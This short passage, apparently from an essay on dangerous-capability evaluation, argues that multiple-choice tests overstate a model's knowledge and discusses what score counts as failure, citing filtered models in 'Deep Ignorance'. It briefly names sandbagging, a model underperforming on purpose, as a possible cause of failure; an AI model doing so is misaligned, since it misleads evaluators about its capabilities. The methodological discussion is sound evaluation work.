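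A developer that wants to rule out dangerous knowledge should therefore prefer a test that tends to overstate it. If a model fails even when the correct answer is among the options, and neither suppression nor sandbagging explains the failure, that is stronger evidence of ignorance than failing only an open question. But it is hard to know what score counts as failure. A developer that insisted on a chance score of 25 per cent would have rejected the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which scored about 40 per cent on the full set of questions despite being trained on almost none of the material.
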